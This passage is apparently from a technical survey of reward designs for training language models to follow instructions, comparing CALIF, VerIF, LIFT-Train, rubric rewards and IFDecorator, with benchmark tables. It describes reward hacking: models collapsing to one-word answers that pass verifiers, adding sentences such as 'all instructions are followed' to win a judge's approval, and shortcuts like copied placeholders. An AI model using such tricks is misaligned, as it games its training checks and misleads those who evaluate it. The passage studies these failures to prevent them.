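$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

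They chose 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score over a large set of answers.

With one constraint, a good answer that meets it earns 2, a poor answer that meets it earns 0.5, and any answer that breaks it earns 0. So "config" still earns more than a full explanation that breaks the constraint, and training still favours the empty answer on prompts where every serious attempt fails. The bonus also matters less when a prompt has many constraints. If $V$ is the number of constraints met, a useless answer that meets all five earns 4.5, while a good answer that meets three earns 4.

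The team applied this reward to the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu model as before:

| Benchmark | Before training | Verifiers alone | Verifiers and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The reward model prevented most of the fall on AlpacaEval 2, but it cut the gain on IFBench from 19 points to less than 5. The comparison isn't quite fair, since this run used eight answers per prompt instead of the usual 16. With fewer attempts, a model is less likely to find an answer that meets a hard constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues also report only one threshold and one pair of bonuses, so other values might keep more of the gain.

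### Rewarding answers that suit the request alone

Yoon and colleagues traced the problem to a term missing from the verifier reward: how likely the answer would be as a reply to the request without its constraints. Their method, CALIF, uses the original model to estimate this. For an answer $y$ to a request $x$, it averages the log-probability of each token:

$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{original}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

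Dividing by the number of tokens, $|y|$, means that long answers don't score lower just for being long.

The team tried giving higher rewards to likelier answers, but this failed. Once a text has repeated a phrase several times, another repetition is easy to predict, so repetition raises the answer's average likelihood. Qwen3-1.7B's answers grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and their quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91 out of 10. The share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 71% to 18%.

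CALIF therefore sets a floor and a ceiling for each prompt. Before training, the original model answers the prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The program scores both answers as replies to the request alone, which gives $\ell_0$ for the constrained answer and $\ell_1$ for the unconstrained one. The reward for a new answer is then

$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

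where $v$ is the share of constraints met. An answer between the bounds that meets no constraint earns nothing. If $\ell_0$ happens to be higher than $\ell_1$, there is no bonus for that prompt, but the ceiling still applies.

Suppose that the original model gives the tokens of its constrained answer a typical probability of 22%, and those of its unconstrained answer 50%. Three new answers that all meet the constraint would earn these rewards:

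| Answer | Typical token probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The single word "config" | 0.3% | 1 |
| A short explanation | 30% | 1.1 |
| One phrase repeated many times | 80% | 0 |

When all the answers to a prompt pass, even a bonus of 0.1 matters, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. If four of eight passing answers earn 1.1 and the others earn 1.0, their advantages are 1 and −1, the same as with a bonus ten times larger. This may be why every bonus the team tried, from 0.001 to 1, kept response quality at about its original level. However, when "config" is the only answer that passes, training still pushes the model towards it, as it does with Pyatkin's formula.

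Results for Qwen3-1.7B show that CALIF needs both bounds:

| Training reward | Constraint satisfaction on IFBench | Response quality | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifiers alone | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF without the floor | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the ceiling | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

Yoon's team also tried the existing remedy, a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. Raising the penalty fiftyfold kept quality at 3.98, but constraint satisfaction reached only 23.0%.

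Across the five model settings, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64%, a little over two fifths of the gain from plain IF-RLVR, which uses verifiers alone. Average response quality rose slightly with CALIF, from 4.51 to 4.59, but fell to 2.96 with plain IF-RLVR. On prompts that the original model failed and the trained model passed, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF and 2.05 with plain IF-RLVR.

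CALIF also beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench. But three of its five losses were on ComplexBench's rating of whether answers are useful and factually correct. That rating changed by less than a point in every setting. CALIF seems to preserve the usefulness of answers without improving it. This makes sense because a fluent answer with a wrong date can be as likely as one with the right date.

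The method adds little compute, at most one extra pass through a model that the training software already keeps in memory. When the team instead gave the same bonus for a high score from a 30-billion-parameter LLM judge, response quality rose slightly more than under CALIF, but constraint satisfaction was two to three points lower. The judge used the same instructions as the final quality rating, which gave it an advantage on that measure.

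On the Tülu model, CALIF reached 29.8% on IFBench, nearly the same as with Pyatkin's reward model. The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, so it's unclear how well either method works on leading models.

### Putting the content into the reward

Both of those methods judge the answer as a whole. LIFT-Train, the training set that Goldstein and colleagues released with LIFT-Bench, instead turns the content of the request into separate constraints. Its 34,258 tasks have the same form as the benchmark's, so the reward includes both the LLM judge's verdicts on content and the program's checks on language and word counts.

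The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on LIFT-Train and, separately, on IFTrain, whose reward covers only checkable constraints. These are the scores after 180 steps:

| Benchmark | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

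Training on LIFT-Train avoided the collapse into tiny answers. The median answer stayed between 389 and 534 words, and no answer under 30 words earned a high reward. Document requests call for longer answers than most IFTrain prompts do, so the lengths aren't directly comparable. But the team also saw no collapse when training on LIFT-Train tasks with no outline, which look more like IFTrain's.

The 40-point gain on LIFT-Bench is harder to interpret because the same judge and formula produced both the training reward and the benchmark score. The model gained about one point or less on the other four benchmarks. Training on LIFT-Train therefore made the model much better at LIFT's own tasks and did no visible harm elsewhere, but there is little sign that the model got better at following instructions in general.

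The judge had an average F1 of 0.73 against human annotators. F1 combines the share of answers of one kind that a judge finds with how often it is right when it reports one. Calculated from the published counts, the judge's F1 was 0.90 for answers that met the requirement and only 0.56 for answers that didn't. Because the judge was this lenient, the model may have learned partly to satisfy it instead of covering the requested content.

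### Dividing the work between code and a judge

Programs count words well and can't judge style, while LLM judges have the opposite strengths. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, measured the difference with pairs of answers in which one broke a constraint. On length, format and keyword constraints, code picked the better answer 61% of the time and the judge, QwQ-32B, only 32%. On style and content, the judge managed 48% and code 13%. (These figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because ties counted as failures.)

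Their method, VerIF, uses the better checker for each kind of constraint. One score is 1 if the code finds that the answer meets every length, format and keyword constraint. The other is 1 if the judge finds that it meets every remaining constraint. The reward is the average of the two.

The training data has about 22,000 prompts, with an average of 6.2 constraints each. To keep the constraints realistic, the team started from existing answers and had a model write constraints that each answer already met. About 78% of the constraints need the judge. Some concern content, so they cover part of the request, but the reward doesn't check the request as a whole.

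Peng's team trained a Tülu 3 model that had not yet learned from preferences:

| Training reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.4 | 63 |
| Code checks only | 74.7 | 59 |
| Judge for every constraint | 81.7 | 70 |
| VerIF | 84.5 | 72 |

Training with code checks alone lowered the model's score on CFBench, which covers a broad range of constraints. Code could check only about a fifth of the constraints in that run, so the reward left out most of what each prompt asked for. This makes the run a harsh test of plain IF-RLVR, whose prompts normally contain only constraints that code can check.

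VerIF also raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0. This gain doesn't prove that VerIF would preserve the answer quality of a model that already performs well. The official Tülu 3, which had learned from preferences, scored 39.9 in the same evaluation. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which started with a higher score than the first model, fell from 16.6 to 15.5 with VerIF.

The judge makes training slow. Even on eight high-end graphics processors, Peng's team needed about three minutes to mark each batch of 512 answers, and marking took up roughly 80% of the total training time. A smaller judge, trained to imitate the first, took two minutes on one processor. The model trained with the smaller judge scored 80.0 on IFEval, 4.5 points lower than the model trained with the original judge.

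### Rubrics and intent checks

A stricter approach rewards an answer only if it meets every requirement, including the request. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no questions written for each prompt. One rubric checks whether the answer recommends five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, orders them from shortest to longest, and replaces two trails from an earlier turn. An answer gets a reward of 1 if a judge says yes to every question and 0 otherwise.

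Experts wrote the rubrics for the AdvancedIF benchmark, but having them write rubrics for a training set would cost too much. The team instead trained one version of Llama 4 Maverick to write rubrics and another to mark answers against them. Training raised the marking model's average F1 against human experts from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini.

Training Llama 4 Maverick with this reward raised its average score on AdvancedIF from 51.4 to 58.1. It gained 2.9 points on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations, and almost nothing on IFEval, where it already scored about 90. AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge were graded by o3-mini, which was not the judge used in training, so the gains there don't depend only on how the training judge scores answers. But the prompts were designed to avoid questions of fact, so a model could invent the walking times for its hikes and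 still earn the full reward.

Early in the project, He and colleagues found that the model had learned to add sentences such as "all instructions are followed", which led the judge to approve bad answers. They added two questions to every rubric, asking whether the answer was free of such remarks and whether its last sentence was complete. They write that this solved the problem, but they give examples as evidence, not measured rates.

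A reward based on the share of questions answered yes gave an average of 53.6. The paper reports 55.7 for a mixture of this reward and one given only for complete success, but the three category scores listed beside that figure average only 52.8. Rewarding only complete success did best overall, though the partial reward did better on instructions carried over from earlier turns (64.4 against 56.4). The benchmark itself counts only complete successes.

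*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single question in place of a full rubric. In its IntentCheck, an LLM judge works out what the user wanted and decides whether the answer delivers it. An answer earns the reward only if it passes this check and all the others. For example, if a user asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, the literal text `<<title>>` would pass a pattern match but fail IntentCheck.

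To test whether this worked, the team wrote "trip wires", prompts designed to elicit known shortcuts. Programs then checked the responses for copied placeholders, dummy lists, meaningless repetition and copied section markers. The results of these checks never entered the reward, so training did not reward the model for evading them. IntentCheck cut the share of trip-wire prompts that led to shortcuts from 14.5% to 7.6%. With only code-based checks, the rate had peaked at 66%. The programs detect only those four kinds of shortcut, so the true rates could be higher.

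A model trained without IntentCheck took more shortcuts than the best model trained with it, yet scored higher on IFEval (90.0% versus 87.4%).

A model learns nothing from an all-or-nothing reward on prompts where all its answers fail. Guo and colleagues therefore added constraints to each prompt until a model passed it only some of the time, and started again if the prompt became too hard. Skipping this step lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's IFEval score by 4.6 points.

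### How accurate does the judge have to be?

The designs differ most in what they pay for an empty answer that meets the constraint. This table assumes one constraint that code can check, one requirement about content, and no mistakes by any checker:

| Reward | Good answer, constraint met | Empty answer, constraint met | Good answer, constraint broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiers alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
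| Verifiers and reward model | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| CALIF | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
| VerIF, or LIFT-Train without an outline | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full rubric, or verifiers and IntentCheck | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the rewards in the last row give no credit for the empty answer, but judges make mistakes. Let $p$ be the share of serious answers that earn the reward and $q$ the share of empty answers that do. Each round of the selection example from the previous section multiplies the ratio of empty to serious answers by $q/p$, so a strict reward still lowers that ratio as long as the judge's mistakes leave $q$ smaller than $p$.

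With verifiers alone, $q$ was 1 and $p$ was 0.2, so the ratio of empty to serious answers grew fivefold each round. If a judge must also approve each answer, and it approves all the serious ones, $q$ falls to the share of empty answers that it wrongly accepts. Empty answers become rarer only if the judge rejects more than 80% of them. If it accepted 58%, as LIFT-Bench's judge did with bad answers, the ratio would still nearly triple each round. With the same judge, empty answers would decline on an easier constraint that 80% of serious answers meet.

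Many of the bad answers that LIFT-Bench's judge accepted probably had subtler faults than a single word, so a judge should catch "config" more often. But He's team saw that a model can also learn to write bad answers that its judge accepts.

### What LLM judges miss in code

Judges may be even less reliable when the reward is supposed to reflect what programmers want. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) collected about 500 pairs of answers for each of three tasks: completing code in an editor, editing code on request, and answering programming questions in a chat. Developers had already chosen their preferred answer in each pair. The researchers asked 13 judges to predict the choice, showing each pair twice with the order swapped.

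| Task | Best judge, when its choice didn't depend on order | Other developers (30 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 68.1% | 83.3% |
| Requested edits | 56.1% | 66.7% |
| Chat | 67.4% | 70.0% |

Guessing would score 50%. The judges' figures also exclude every pair on which a judge's choice changed when the answers were swapped. The best judge on chat, a model trained specifically for judging, picked the developer's choice in both orders for only 24.4% of pairs, which implies that it chose the same answer both times on little more than a third of them. A reward based on such comparisons would depend partly on which answer came first.

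The developers' figures set a low ceiling, because preferences vary from person to person. The figures also come from only 30 pairs per task, so the judges' disadvantage on chat could be due to chance. The judges were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models may do better.

To find out what caused the disagreements, Mittal and colleagues had a model score each pair on qualities such as clarity and error handling. They then estimated how much each quality influenced the developers and the judges, and found significant differences for eight qualities. In chats, judges gave too much weight to explanations of the code and too little to details specific to the user's problem. In edits and completions, they undervalued code with explicit logic. A model trained to score well with these judges would probably explain more than developers want.

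LLM judges do better on narrower questions, so asking a judge whether one requirement is met is safer than asking which answer is better overall. In *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025) combined several judging methods to decide whether code worked, with a correct solution available for comparison. For writing and repairing code, the combined judgments agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

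### Comparing the designs

The studies used different models and benchmarks, so the scores in this table are comparable only within a row:

| Design | What it adds to the verifiers | Effect on constraint satisfaction | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (Pyatkin and colleagues) | Predicted human preference | IFBench: 30, against 44.6 with verifiers alone | Tülu 3 8B |
| CALIF | Likelihood of the answer given only the request | IFBench: 34.6, against 44.9 with verifiers alone | Five settings, 1.7 to 8 billion parameters |
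| LIFT-Train | Judged content, by section where there is an outline | IFBench: 27.8, against 43.0 with IFTrain | Qwen2.5-7B; also two 32-billion-parameter models |
| VerIF | Judged style and content constraints | IFEval: 84.5, against 74.7 with code checks alone | Tülu 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model |
| Rubrics (AdvancedIF) | Every requirement, marked by a judge | IFEval: 90.0, against 89.9 before training | Llama 4 Maverick |
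| IFDecorator | Judged intent | IFEval: at most 87.4, against 90.0 without IntentCheck | Four models, 7 to 32 billion parameters |

CALIF provides the strongest evidence that a reward can improve constraint satisfaction without making answers worse, because Yoon's team measured both on the same prompts and compared CALIF with plain IF-RLVR in every setting. Rubrics cover more of what a user asks for, but He and colleagues didn't compare their rubric-based reward with one from verifiers alone, so it's unclear how much of their gain came from the rubrics and how much from further training.

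### Tests and constraint checks together

None of these training experiments rewarded a model for both passing functional tests and meeting constraints. IFDecorator's training set leaves out coding, mathematics and logic prompts. When Guo's team put those prompts back, the 7-billion-parameter model's IFEval score fell by 4.4 points and its average on general benchmarks fell by 4.8. Their reward didn't include functional tests, so the drop doesn't show that a joint reward for code would fail.

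The necessary checks already exist. SWE-Gate pairs a functional test with a constraint test for each bug, and VeriCode's verifiers work on problems that have tests of their own. Let $T$ be 1 if the code passes its functional tests and 0 if it doesn't, and let $I_j$ be the verdict on constraint $j$. A strict joint reward would be

$$r = T \times I_1 \times I_2 \times \cdots \times I_k$$

A strong model could learn from this reward. GPT-5.5 would have earned it on 160 of SWE-Gate's 303 tasks (53%), and GPT-4o-mini on 13 (4%). Even if GPT-4o-mini had the same chance of success on every task, 16 attempts per task would produce no success on about half of them.

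A more forgiving version would pay half for working code and the other half according to the share of constraints met:

$$r = T \times \frac{1 + \text{mean}(I)}{2}$$

Tidy code that doesn't work would still earn nothing, and a weak model would have something to learn from. But either version would have the faults of both checks. For example, the recursive Fibonacci function with a `for` loop that does nothing could earn the full reward.
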